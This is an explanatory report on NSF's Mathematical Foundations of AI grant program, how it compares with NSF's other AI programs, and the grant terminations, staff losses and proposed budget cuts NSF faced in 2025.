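# The NSF Mathematical Foundations of AI program, NSF's other AI programs and the 2025 funding cuts

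## How NSF funds research, and what MFAI set out to do in 2024

Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI) is a grant program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research outside medicine, mostly at universities. NSF opened the program in May 2024 to fund mathematical theory that explains what AI systems can do, where they fail, and how engineers might build systems whose reliability they can prove. The program is small, with up to $8.5 million a year for new awards. It made its first awards in 2025, the same year NSF terminated existing grants, lost staff and faced proposed budget cuts.

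### From a call to a grant

NSF was founded in 1950 and has eight directorates, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Each directorate covers a broad area, such as engineering or biology, and contains smaller divisions. MFAI is in the Division of Mathematical Sciences (DMS), part of the Directorate for Mathematical and Physical Sciences. Program directors, also called program officers, run the programs. They usually begin with a solicitation, a published call for proposals that states what the program will fund, its expected budget and when proposals are due.

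According to NSF, a program officer checks that a proposal is complete and, in most cases, sends it to at least three outside experts, who review it separately or meet as a panel. They judge its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, approved those two criteria; the Trump administration later dismissed all 22 board members, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026). The reviewers only advise the program officer, who considers their advice alongside the rest of the portfolio and makes a recommendation to the division director. If the director approves an award, it is issued by a grants officer in a separate office, who is the only official in the process able to commit the government's money.

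NSF tries to tell applicants the outcome within six months, so those with an October deadline should hear by about April. A shortage of staff or money at any stage can delay the decision. A delay is different from a refusal, and both are different from a termination, in which NSF cancels a grant it has already awarded.

NSF grants come in two kinds. NSF's *Award & Continued Support* defines a standard grant as a set level of support for a set period, with no stated intention to pay more. Under a continuing grant, NSF pays for a first period, usually a year, and states that it intends to pay for further periods if funds are available and the results warrant it. NSF's award rules give these later instalments high priority and normally exempt them from competing with new proposals. NSF can still reduce them, though it calls reductions rare "in the absence of major unanticipated fiscal year constraints".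 Continuing grants let a program start more projects in a given year because it pays only the first instalments that year, but part of the next year's budget is then already committed to later instalments.

MFAI opened under this system, which is changing. Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's director, announced in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026) that the agency was consolidating and simplifying its funding opportunities.

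### The programs before MFAI

NSF had been funding this kind of theory for years. *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (NSF 24-569), the 2024 solicitation that opened MFAI, lists several forerunners.

The oldest is TRIPODS, short for Transdisciplinary Research in Principles of Data Science. It followed a 2016 workshop of computer scientists, mathematicians and statisticians, whose fields had, in NSF's words, "developed different terminology and formalisms for overlapping concepts". NSF's *Transdisciplinary Research in Principles of Data Science Phase I* offered small institutes up to $500,000 a year for three years if all three fields took part. NSF planned to make eight to ten awards with $12 million. It made 12, worth $17.7 million, according to the computing researchers' CCC Blog post *New NSF Transdisciplinary Research in Principles of Data Science TRIPODS Awards* (2017).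 The winners' subjects ranged from the topology of data, at Ohio State, to learning under uncertainty and privacy constraints, at Cornell.

In a second phase, NSF gave far more money to fewer teams. It put $25 million into two five-year institutes in 2020 and $20 million into two more in 2022. By then, the universities of Washington, Wisconsin-Madison and California at Santa Cruz, which each had a small institute in 2017, had joined the University of Chicago in a single large one.

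The next programs narrowed the subject from data science to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. For Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning (MoDL), NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, planned to split the cost of two five-year projects (NSF, 2020). NSF announced $10 million each for teams led by the University of California, Berkeley, and Johns Hopkins University. It noticed that many of the ideas in this first competition suited "smaller agile teams". A year later, it offered 15 to 20 awards of up to $1.2 million each, from a total of $15 million, through its SCALE MoDL solicitation, in which SCALE stands for "Stimulating Collaborative Advances Leveraging Expertise". The Simons Foundation had dropped out and NSF's social science directorate had joined, so SCALE MoDL had the same four sponsoring directorates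 as MFAI.

NSF then invited teams to submit proposals on deep-learning theory to its existing programs, under those programs' rules and deadlines, rather than holding another competition. Its 2021 letter to researchers, *Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning and Related Areas*, did not mention a separate budget.

The last forerunner was a theme on the foundations of machine learning in the first call for AI Research Institutes, NSF's large multi-university centers. In that call, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), NSF described machine learning as still "as much an art as a science". An institute under this theme would study why each successful method works and under what conditions, how a system can learn causes as well as correlations, and what general principles govern the design of deep networks. It could receive $16 million to $20 million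 over four to five years.

### What the 2024 call argued and asked for

By 2024 NSF thought these investments had produced "important advances" but that AI still had "a surprisingly limited mathematical foundation". In the solicitation, NSF began its case for a new program with AI's successes in areas such as protein folding and drug synthesis. It wrote that no discipline could clearly explain either the power or the limits of the systems behind them. It predicted that these gaps in understanding would "soon limit advances in machine learning" and judged it "increasingly unlikely" that more computing power and experimentation alone would close them.

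NSF offered no measurements to support this judgment, which combines a forecast about progress with a claim about what engineers know. The forecast could be wrong, because models might keep improving for years through scale and trial and error. Even then, engineers might be unable to predict when a model will fail, and that would still be a reason to develop theory.

The call set four research goals:

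- to understand mathematically what determines the capabilities and limits of current and emerging AI systems, including foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) and federated learning (training across many devices or institutions without pooling their data);
- to develop mathematically grounded principles for designing and analyzing AI;
- to find rigorous ways of characterizing and validating learning algorithms and their predictions, and to enable "provably reliable" general-purpose systems;
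- to encourage new collaborations between fields and institutions.

NSF added quantifying uncertainty to the third goal in its slides for a June 12, 2024 webinar, also titled *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Applicants could draw on almost any area of mathematics, and the solicitation's examples include statistics, optimization, topology, formal logic and algebraic geometry.

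NSF hoped such work would explain double descent, among other puzzles. Statistics textbooks warn against models with too many parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set in training. A curve with 20 coefficients fitted to 20 noisy points will pass through all of them but often swing wildly in between, so it predicts new points badly. As a model grows, its error on new data tends to fall at first, then climb to a peak near the size at which the model can only just reproduce its training data. Past that size, the error can fall again, sometimes below its earlier low. One explanation is that a much larger model can fit the same data in countless ways, and common training methods tend to settle on a comparatively smooth one. Mathematicians can prove versions of this for simple linear models, but deep networks are much harder to analyze.

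In-context learning is another. If a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is given the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 7, 3 and 9, followed by a lone 4, it may well continue with 11. It has picked up the rule (double the number and add three) from the prompt, without any change to its parameters. A theory would have to establish what procedure the network carries out and what in its training produced it. NSF also asked why networks often still work after pruning, which removes many of their connections, and why training on artificial data can help.

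### What a rigorous guarantee looks like

The third goal is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. Say a hospital tests a finished model on 10,000 scans, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, and the model gets 200 of them wrong, or 2%. Its true error rate, over all such scans, could be higher if the sample happened to be easy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how misleading the sample is likely to be. Write *p* for the true error rate, *p̂* for the measured one and *n* for the number of test cases. Then for any margin *t*,

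P(*p* − *p̂* ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²).

For 99% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.01 and solving for the margin gives *t* = √(ln 100 / (2*n*)) = √(4.605 / 20,000), or about 0.015. The hospital can state with 99% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3.5%. The 99% refers to the random choice of test set, since at most one set in a hundred would understate the true error rate by that margin or more.

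The inequality holds for any model, whether a neural network or a rule of thumb, as long as nobody tuned the model on the test cases. This generality makes the limit loose, and an exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes lowers it to about 2.4%.

Both figures depend on future cases coming from the same distribution as the test cases. Suppose 1% of the test scans came from an older type of machine, and the model got 60% of those wrong and about 1.4% of the others. Its overall error is still 2%. If the hospital then opens a second site where half the scans come from old machines, the error rate there rises to about 31%. This doesn't contradict the bound, which doesn't apply to the new mix of scans. An attacker who could choose the inputs would do even more damage. NSF wrote in its 2019 institutes call that reliability must go well beyond scores on a particular test set, and that an algorithm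 can withstand random noise and still fail under deliberate attack.

The bound meets part of MFAI's third goal because it validates an algorithm and quantifies the uncertainty of its error rate. It does not show which individual predictions are wrong. It also falls well short of a provably reliable general-purpose system, since people use such a system in ways that no fixed distribution describes, and many of its answers are not simply right or wrong. The bound does not help with the first two goals because it does not examine how the model works. It does not explain why the model errs on 2% of cases rather than 20%, or how to build a better one.

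Theorists would like to predict that 2% from the training data, without a separate test. Hoeffding's inequality can do this in principle, but the guarantee must then hold for every model that training might have produced, because training selects the one that does best on the data. With *N* possible models, the margin grows to √((ln *N* + ln 100) / 2*n*). A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so ln *N* is about 11 billion. With a million training examples, the margin is about 74, which makes the guarantee useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Yet large networks often do well on new data, and MFAI's first goal includes finding out why.

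### Who could apply, and for how much

Four directorates sponsored the program: Mathematical and Physical Sciences; Computer and Information Science and Engineering; Engineering; and Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences. NSF wanted teams to reflect that mix of fields as far as the project called for it. Each proposal had to address at least one "key technical obstacle" and describe what the team would try if its first approach failed. Researchers whose main job was at a company could not lead or hold a senior role, and nobody could lead or co-lead more than one proposal per round. The deadlines were October 10, 2024; October 10, 2025; and October 9, 2026.

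Every team also had to submit a collaboration plan of up to two pages, even if all its members worked at the same university. NSF added two review criteria to its usual two. Reviewers considered whether the collaboration plan was compelling and showed what each field contributed, and how clearly the proposal set out its mathematical and theoretical innovations. Together, these criteria put mathematicians working alone at a disadvantage, as well as teams with an impressive new system but no new theory.

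Awards were to last 36 months and total between $500,000 and $1.5 million each. NSF anticipated making up to 15 in each round, from a pool of up to $8.5 million. It could fund 15 only if they averaged about $567,000 or less, near the bottom of the range. The full pool would cover eight awards of $1 million or five of $1.5 million. In the webinar, NSF said it expected to make roughly 8 to 15 awards a year, which fits this arithmetic better.

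These calculations assume that each year's pool pays for its awards in full. NSF could instead use continuing grants and start fifteen $1 million projects for $5 million in the first year, but if it started another fifteen in each of the next two years, the third year would cost $15 million.

| Program | Money per award, per year | Length of award |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPODS, first phase | up to $500,000 | 3 years |
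| TRIPODS, second phase | $2 million to $2.5 million on average | 5 years |
| Institute on foundations of machine learning | up to $4 million | 4 to 5 years |
| MoDL | up to $2 million | 5 years |
| SCALE MoDL | up to $400,000 | up to 3 years |
| MFAI | about $167,000 to $500,000 | 3 years |

An average award of $567,000 comes to $189,000 a year, or $63,000 each if split equally among three investigators from different fields, including their universities' overhead charges. All three rounds could cost at most $25.5 million, not much more than the $20 million NSF was prepared to spend on a single institute.

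## NSF's other AI programs and how MFAI differs from them

### The AI Research Institutes

When NSF opened MFAI in May 2024, it already had 25 AI Research Institutes, the first seven of which date from 2020. By July 2025 there were 29, with about 1,000 faculty, students and staff doing the research, according to NSF AIVO (2025), the hub that connects the institutes.

An institute is a center shared by several organizations. It has an outside advisory board and a manager who is not the lead researcher. In its 2023 call for new institutes, NSF kept the award size of the 2019 call and asked applicants to plan both foundational and use-inspired research. Foundational research develops theory and methods that don't depend on any one application. In use-inspired research, researchers work on a practical problem, such as designing a new material, and try to learn something about AI in the process.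 MFAI doesn't require both kinds, so a team can work on theory alone.

Most institutes also have outside backers. NSF's booklet *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* lists five federal partners and six private ones. The Department of Homeland Security and IBM, for instance, help pay for a Santa Barbara-led institute on cyberattacks. Amazon and Google support one at Georgia Tech that develops AI to help older people with mild cognitive impairment live at home.

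The 2023 call first led to two astronomy institutes, the NSF-Simons AI Institute for the Sky (SkAI) and the NSF-Simons AI Institute for Cosmic Origins (CosmicAI), which joined the network in 2024. The Simons Foundation pays half the cost, and the call offered each institute up to $10 million from each funder over five years. New telescopes will soon produce more data than astronomers can examine, so NSF asked for AI that could pick out rare events, stand in for slow simulations, or classify objects quickly enough for other telescopes to follow up.

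SkAI and CosmicAI are institutes that apply AI to astronomy. They are not theory or safety programs, although NSF noted that some of their work might require interpretable methods with well-understood errors. The Simons Foundation had earlier agreed to split the cost of MoDL, a forerunner of MFAI, but it does not sponsor MFAI. There is no documented link between MFAI and either institute.

### The July 2025 round

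NSF terminated many existing grants in 2025, but on July 29 of that year it also announced $100 million for five institutes and the AIVO hub, with contributions from Capital One and Intel. Three of the institutes were renewals from the 2020 group: the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML) in Texas, one in Colorado that builds AI partners for classroom groups, and one in Illinois that uses AI to discover molecules. The two new ones were a materials institute led by Cornell and the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), led by Brown.

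NSF wants ARIA to develop assistants that are safer, more effective and better at adapting to the person using them. The institute almost certainly came from a theme in the 2023 call named "Strengthening AI", since the only other theme for 2025 was materials. NSF set three goals under that theme, and every proposal had to address all of them:

- Grounding: a system should understand the concepts it works with, including its own risks and limits.
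- Instructibility: experiments should show that it changes its behavior appropriately when someone without technical training corrects it.
- Alignment: its behavior should match the facts of its subject, society's expectations and people's intentions, and the team needs a rigorous plan to measure this.

NSF warned that proposals relying mainly on larger models and more data would not qualify without a compelling reason to expect breakthroughs. It expressed a similar doubt about scale when it opened MFAI a year later. ARIA and MFAI call for different kinds of evidence. An ARIA researcher can show that an assistant is instructible by testing it with users, whereas an MFAI team would look for a mathematical account of when correction works or fails. There is no documented link between ARIA and MFAI.

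NSF had planned two or more awards under "Strengthening AI". ARIA was the only new institute outside materials that it announced that July.

### The institute closest to MFAI

IFML is the closest to MFAI in subject. It began under the 2019 theme on the foundations of machine learning, which NSF names among MFAI's forerunners. IFML's renewal is worth $20 million over five years, according to UT Austin News' *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability to Support Breakthroughs*.

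The award summary, reproduced in HigherGov's *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning*, divides the research into four parts. The first covers better ways to train and run large generative models, including methods that go beyond first-order optimization. A first-order method adjusts a model's parameters using only the slope of its error. A second-order method also uses how the slope changes, which can reduce the number of steps but requires more computation for each one.

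The second part is a mathematical theory of foundation models. Its practical aim is to adapt a model to a new field with as little extra data and computing as possible.

The third subject is diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. These models can copy images from their training data, and the researchers want them to learn the general distribution instead. They will also use diffusion for inverse problems, such as reconstructing a medical scan from incomplete measurements.

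The last part deals with the robustness and safety of models used on data that differ from their training data. With a theory of such shifts, a hospital could estimate how much worse its model might perform at a second site with older scanners.

The second and fourth parts would fit easily within MFAI's goals. But IFML must also apply its work to medical imaging, biology and automated theorem proving, and it is helping to expand a large online master's program. UT Austin News lists 11 member organizations for IFML, including Microsoft Research. MFAI does not allow company researchers to hold senior roles. NSF's computing directorate manages the IFML award, and its mathematics division runs MFAI.

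IFML has not received all its money in advance either. According to HigherGov, NSF had committed $6.5 million of the $20 million by September 2025. The remaining instalments depend on later budgets, as they would under a continuing grant.

### Which institutes NSF has renewed

An institute is not guaranteed a second five years of funding. In June 2025, NSF told Amy McGovern by email that it would not renew funding for AI2ES, the institute she directs on trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography. The institute, led by the University of Oklahoma, had received $20 million and was expecting $20 million more, KALW (2025) reported.

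NSF's reasons for not renewing AI2ES's funding are unclear. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that an NSF spokesperson praised the early institutes and said that more awards "remain possible, subject to appropriations". McGovern said the decision "destroys AI2ES", because smaller grants to one or two researchers could not hold together a team from seven universities. NSF let the award period end as planned rather than terminating it early, and the institute had another year to spend the remaining money.

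In 2026 NSF renewed at least three more institutes:

- The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), led by MIT, received five more years. Its funding rose from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*.
- The Institute for Advances in Optimization (AI4OPT), led by Georgia Tech, received $20 million through 2031, as Tang (2026), in *NSF Awards $20M to USC and Collaborators to Renew AI Institute*, reported in September.
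- The Institute for Adult Learning and Online Education (AI-ALOE), also at Georgia Tech, received $18.4 million through 2031, as Johnson (2026), in *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*, reported in October.

NSF has renewed four of the seven institutes from 2020 and turned down AI2ES. The Department of Agriculture funds the other two. AI4OPT and AI-ALOE are among the 11 institutes that followed in 2021.

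Two of the renewed institutes plan work close to MFAI's subject. MIT News describes IAIFI's new interest as the "physics of AI", which means using ideas and tools from physics to understand and improve AI systems. Its researchers already build symmetries and exactness guarantees into neural networks. AI4OPT researchers want to design a model around the decisions it will support, so that it can be smaller, cheaper to train and easier to explain. Alper Atamtürk, who leads part of that research, told AI4OPT that success would mean showing that "better AI does not have to mean bigger AI". He wants to demonstrate this in power grids and supply chains, so the theory is again tied to an application.

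NSF had not reissued the 2023 call, and researchers hoping to start a new institute had no deadline to work toward in September 2026, according to *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), an article by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) in 2023 to fund research on safety guarantees for systems that contain machine-learned parts, such as a car that uses a neural network to recognize pedestrians. The philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures helped pay for it.

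SLES started from the weakness in the hospital's guarantee, which relied on conditions staying the same. NSF required proposers to define safety precisely for the whole system, not just its learned part. For an automatic brake, a team might specify that the car will stop before reaching any pedestrian visible at 40 meters, provided it is traveling below a certain speed. Showing that the vision network recognizes 99% of pedestrians would not be enough, because the brake might respond too slowly or the missed 1% might all be people walking at night.

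Teams also had to support any safety claim with rigorous evidence, either a mathematical proof or an analysis confirmed by experiments. NSF accepted that a guarantee covering every possible input might be impossible. Researchers could instead test a system under systematically generated conditions that were realistic but pessimistic, and develop ways to monitor it for unexpected behavior once it was in use.

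SLES had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in October 2023.

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program overlaps with MFAI's third goal, on validation and provable reliability, but SLES projects had to produce evidence about the safety of a system. An MFAI team could meet the program's requirements by spending three years explaining double descent, even if the work made no particular system safer. NSF does not list SLES among MFAI's predecessors.

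### Computing instead of grants

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which NSF launched in January 2024, gives researchers computing time, data and models rather than money. Federal agencies, companies and universities supply these resources.

NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting service. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a $35 million, five-year award to set up an operations center with its counterpart in Texas, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The center will build a single national portal, help users, coordinate the organizations that supply resources and take over suitable functions from the pilot. The award funds the center and its services, so the amount of computing available will still depend largely on the suppliers.

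A month earlier, NSF had announced a separate $100 million program of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. State and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies are to work together on the hubs to expand access to computing. NSF will begin with ten hubs and encourage them to connect with the national centers, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

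The NAIRR pilot and MFAI have no documented link, but theorists may need both. To check whether a theorem about double descent holds for deep networks, a team has to train networks of many sizes. After paying for people and overhead, a team with an average MFAI award would have little left for that much computing.

### AI for mathematics

The Artificial Intelligence, Formal Methods, and Mathematical Reasoning (AIMing) program supports the use of AI to do mathematics, whereas MFAI supports mathematical research that helps explain AI. The two are easy to confuse. They began within three months of each other, and their documented link is that the Division of Mathematical Sciences leads both. AIMing teams work on AI that proposes conjectures or finds proofs, and on proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a proof. In its solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence, Formal Methods,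 and Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), NSF planned six to ten awards per round, with up to $6 million available a year. The last listed deadline was February 5, 2026.

### How MFAI compares

| Program | What it supports | Size and length | Funders besides NSF | Calls for proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFAI | Team projects on the theory of AI | $500,000 to $1.5 million over 3 years | None | Last scheduled deadline October 2026 |
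| AI Research Institutes | Centers combining theory and use | $16 million to $20 million over 4 to 5 years | Federal agencies, companies, a foundation | No deadline listed in September 2026 |
| SkAI and CosmicAI | Centers applying AI to astronomy | Up to $20 million each over 5 years | Simons Foundation (half) | Closed in February 2024 |
| SLES | Projects on evidence of system safety | $10.9 million in first awards | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | Second deadline January 2024 |
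| NAIRR pilot | Access to computing, data and models | Resources, not grants | Agencies, companies and universities supply resources | Moving to a permanent operations center |
| AIMing | Team projects using AI to do mathematics | $500,000 to $1.2 million over up to 3 years | None | Last listed deadline February 2026 |

MFAI's small awards suit its purpose in some ways. Three or four people can work on a theorem without a managing director or an advisory board, and NSF can fund work on several competing explanations of the same puzzle for the price of one center. But a center can release large open models or keep a group of specialists together for a decade, which such a small team cannot do.

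Half the money for SkAI and CosmicAI comes from the Simons Foundation rather than Congress. MFAI depends entirely on NSF, so a cut to the agency or its mathematics division could reduce the program, with no other funder to make up the difference.

MFAI is also a very small part of NSF's spending on AI. The agency invests "over $700 million each year", according to its web page *Super Intelligence*, which used the term "artificial intelligence" until a 2026 order changed it. MFAI's maximum of $8.5 million a year is about 1.2% of $700 million. The 29 institutes, at roughly $4 million each, would cost about $116 million a year, nearly 14 times MFAI's maximum, although partners pay some of that.

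The 1.2% is only a rough guide because NSF may not count the two figures in the same way. The $8.5 million is a ceiling on new awards in one program. The larger figure appears on a page that covers both fundamental AI research and the use of AI across all fields of science, and NSF's 2027 budget request lists AI among its agency-wide investments. The larger figure may therefore include projects in biology or engineering that use AI as a tool. IFML and other institutes also do theoretical work, so the percentage isn't the share of NSF's AI money that goes to theory.

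## The terminations, staff losses and proposed cuts of 2025

In 2025 NSF lost about a third of its staff, terminated more than 1,700 grants, was slow to make new ones and faced a proposal to cut its budget by more than half. Terminations harm only teams that already have grants. MFAI's first applicants had submitted proposals in October 2024 and could expect an answer around April 2025, so delays, which staff losses can make worse, were a greater risk to them. A budget request has no legal force until Congress acts, but NSF began planning around this one before Congress had voted.

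### Staff losses in early 2025

The Trump administration took office on January 20 and tried that month to freeze payments on existing NSF grants. A temporary restraining order lifted the freeze, The New York Times reported in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (Miller and Zimmer, 2025). The restraining order also barred NSF from terminating grants to comply with the president's executive orders, one of which called for an end to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs.

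On February 18, NSF fired about a tenth of its roughly 1,700 staff. According to Michigan Public's *National Science Foundation fires roughly 10% of its workforce* (2025), the agency said it was complying with an executive order to shrink the federal workforce. The 170 people dismissed included 86 probationary employees, who are relatively new to their posts and so have less legal protection. *NSF Begins Reinstating Some Probationary Employees After Mass Layoffs* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the other 84 were part-time experts who helped program officers with merit review. NSF's union estimated that about 120 more people had accepted a government offer to resign and keep their pay through September.

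Nine days after the firings, a federal judge ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets policy for the federal workforce, could not direct other agencies to make layoffs. NSF then reinstated 84 of the probationary employees with back pay (Zhang, 2025, *NSF Reinstating Probationary Employees*), but not the experts.

### The April priorities and the termination letters

NSF (2025) published a statement of priorities on April 18, signed by its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan. NSF wrote that efforts to broaden participation in science "must aim to create opportunities for all Americans everywhere" and must not favor some groups over others. It would also stop supporting research to combat misinformation if the research could be used to infringe on free speech. Researchers could still study a particular group when the scientific question required it, for example to develop technology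 for people with disabilities.

NSF added answers to researchers' questions over the following months. It said there was no list of words to avoid. It named AI, quantum science, biotechnology and translational science (turning research into practical uses) among the administration's priorities, but said it would continue to fund all fields of science and engineering.

The first termination letters went out the same day as the statement. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, put the total at 402 grants and $233 million. Noam Ross, who was building a public database of terminated grants, told Miller and Zimmer that many of the grants in it were also on a list of 3,483 "questionable projects" compiled under Senator Ted Cruz. Democrats on the House science committee had published a rebuttal of Cruz's report that week, saying his staff had misread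 scientific terms such as "biodiversity" as references to DEI.

The terminations also affected work on AI. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for research on AI literacy, which she had thought was "totally safe". NSF gave her no specific reason, but she suspected it was the word "misinformation" in the project's abstract.

By April 25 NSF had terminated more than 1,000 grants, according to a union list described in *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines* (Zhang, 2025). NSF refused to consider appeals, reasoning that it had not accused the researchers of misconduct or of breaching their terms, so they had no allegation to dispute. Panchanathan resigned on April 24, effective immediately, according to *NSF Continues Grant Terminations; Director Resigns* (Seger, 2025).

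### Which fields lost grants

By May 21, NSF had listed 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations. Of these, 839 (48%) were in STEM education and 320 (18%) were in the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025), by the education research association AERA, reports that nearly 200 of the terminated grants belonged to Harvard University and that the government was cancelling Harvard's federal grants more generally.

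An earlier outside count, Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, covers every directorate:

| Directorate | Grants terminated | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| STEM Education | 417 | $322.7 million |
| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 266 | $77.6 million |
| Engineering | 94 | $33.5 million |
| Computer and Information Science and Engineering | 85 | $44.6 million |
| Geosciences | 52 | $36.5 million |
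| Biological Sciences | 46 | $28.0 million |
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships | 46 | $62.2 million |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 30 | $6.4 million |
| Office of the Director | 7 | $4.9 million |

This count is undated, but its total of 1,043 suggests late April or early May 2025. By May 21, NSF's list had about twice as many STEM education terminations, so combining rows from the two counts would be misleading. In the earlier count, all four directorates that sponsor MFAI had lost grants. Mathematical and Physical Sciences, which runs the program, accounted for about 3% of the terminated grants and 1% of their value.

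### New awards slow down

The damage to mathematics is much clearer in the figures for new awards. In mid-April, the journal Science reported that NSF had frozen all new research grants on DOGE's orders. NSF declined to confirm the report. *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees*, an article by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, reports that the grants office also returned proposals awaiting its final signature to their program officers for a second review. Program officers had already recommended these projects for funding, but the researchers had not yet received money for them.

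NSF then began screening proposals for topics that might conflict with its priorities. It could send a proposal back as "returned without review" even after outside experts had reviewed it, on the grounds that NSF had not made a final decision. Zhang reported that by early May NSF had also stopped paying out grant money, including yearly instalments on existing grants.

By May 21, NSF had awarded $32 million in new mathematics grants, compared with an average of $113 million by that date over the previous ten years. That 72% drop was the second largest of any subject, after an 85% drop in physics, according to Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts*. New grant funding across NSF was down 51% by the same date, according to EHN's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*, which summarizes a New York Times analysis.

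Scientific American also found that the government had revoked more than $14 million promised to mathematics programs. Grant Witness had counted $6.4 million for the entire mathematical and physical sciences directorate, but the two counts have different dates and may use different definitions. Even using the higher figure, the $81 million shortfall in new awards was nearly six times as large as the terminations.

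### Fewer executives and no divisions

On May 8, NSF told its staff that it was abolishing all 37 of its divisions and would drastically reduce the number of programs within them (Mervis, 2025, *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions*). A spokesperson said NSF wanted fewer senior executives and new non-executive posts that better met its needs.

The next day NSF told staff in a memo, *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), that it planned to reduce its senior executive positions from 143 to 59 and its temporary workforce from 368 people to about 70. Many of the temporary staff were rotators, academics who work at NSF for a few years and bring recent research experience to its funding decisions. In October 2024, rotators led 18 of NSF's 36 divisions, according to AIP's FYI, a science policy news service.

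NSF intended to keep temporary posts that supported presidential priorities, including AI, as well as rotators in key leadership positions. This could have helped MFAI, but NSF had not yet decided which posts qualified.

The memo cited "proposed future year budgets" as one reason for having fewer executives, so NSF was reshaping its workforce partly around a budget that Congress had not approved. On the day of the memo, a federal court temporarily halted layoffs at several agencies, and NSF suspended its own layoffs and the closure of a STEM education division devoted to equity.

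NSF later turned the five divisions of its mathematical and physical sciences directorate into sections covering the same fields, according to a message from the directorate's leaders. The Division of Mathematical Sciences, which housed MFAI, therefore became a mathematics section.

### The budget request for 2026

On May 2, the White House asked Congress to give NSF $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, nearly 57% less than its budget at the time. NSF last had a budget that small in 2001, according to *Trump proposes smallest National Science Foundation budget in decades* (Hiar, 2025). The White House wanted to end support for climate and clean energy research, what it called "woke" social science, and "low priority areas of science", but maintain funding for AI and quantum science.

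NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025), published on May 30, gave the details. Its comparisons are with NSF's spending plan for 2024:

| Budget line | 2024 plan | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI across NSF | $635.7 million | $655.2 million | +3.1% |
| AI within mathematical and physical sciences | $73.1 million | $90.1 million | +23.3% |
| AI within the computing directorate | $342.2 million | $284.5 million | −16.8% |
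| All mathematical and physical sciences | $1,554.2 million | $515.3 million | −66.8% |
| Mathematics alone | $227.3 million | $56.8 million | −75.0% |
| All of the computing directorate | $989.4 million | $346.3 million | −65.0% |

The proposed budget protected AI in the sense that NSF's total spending on it would have risen slightly, before inflation, while the agency's overall budget would have shrunk sharply. In the computing directorate, AI's share would have risen from 35% to 82%, leaving about $62 million for all other computing research, compared with $647 million in 2024. These figures are rough because NSF's AI total overlaps with other topics.

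The request would have cut mathematics funding by three-quarters. But one of its chapters, NSF's *Directorate for Mathematical and Physical Sciences (MPS)*, also describes plans to strengthen "the Science of AI", including research on its theoretical underpinning. MFAI might therefore have survived such a cut better than a program on number theory, though it would still have depended on mathematicians whose other NSF funding was disappearing.

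Congress did not adopt the request. In July, the Senate's appropriations committee backed $9.0 billion for NSF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The budget Congress eventually enacted was only 3% below the 2025 level, according to Physics Today (2026).

### Court rulings over the summer

On June 23, a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction ordering NSF to reinstate grants it had terminated by form letter to University of California researchers. By the end of the month, NSF was reinstating 114 awards at 45 institutions. Researchers could again draw on the unspent money, but NSF did not move the end dates to make up for the lost weeks. A team that needed more time had to apply for an extension, which came with no extra funds. The injunction did not help researchers with no University of California connection, and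 the case was still undecided.

A federal court also struck down NSF's plan to cap the rate it pays universities for overhead, known as indirect costs, at 15%. NSF went back to paying the rates it had negotiated with each university. But it added a clause to new awards letting it apply the cap later if the courts allowed, so a university accepting an MFAI grant that summer could not be sure of its overhead rate for the full three years.

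In July, the Supreme Court lifted the block on layoffs, and NSF went ahead with its executive cuts, as Government Executive's *NSF slashes most career executive roles after shedding one-third of staff* (2025) reported. Most of those affected could stay in other posts. The union said NSF had lost nearly 600 employees since January. The administration had also announced that NSF would have to leave its headquarters to make room for the housing department.

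### The same money for fewer projects

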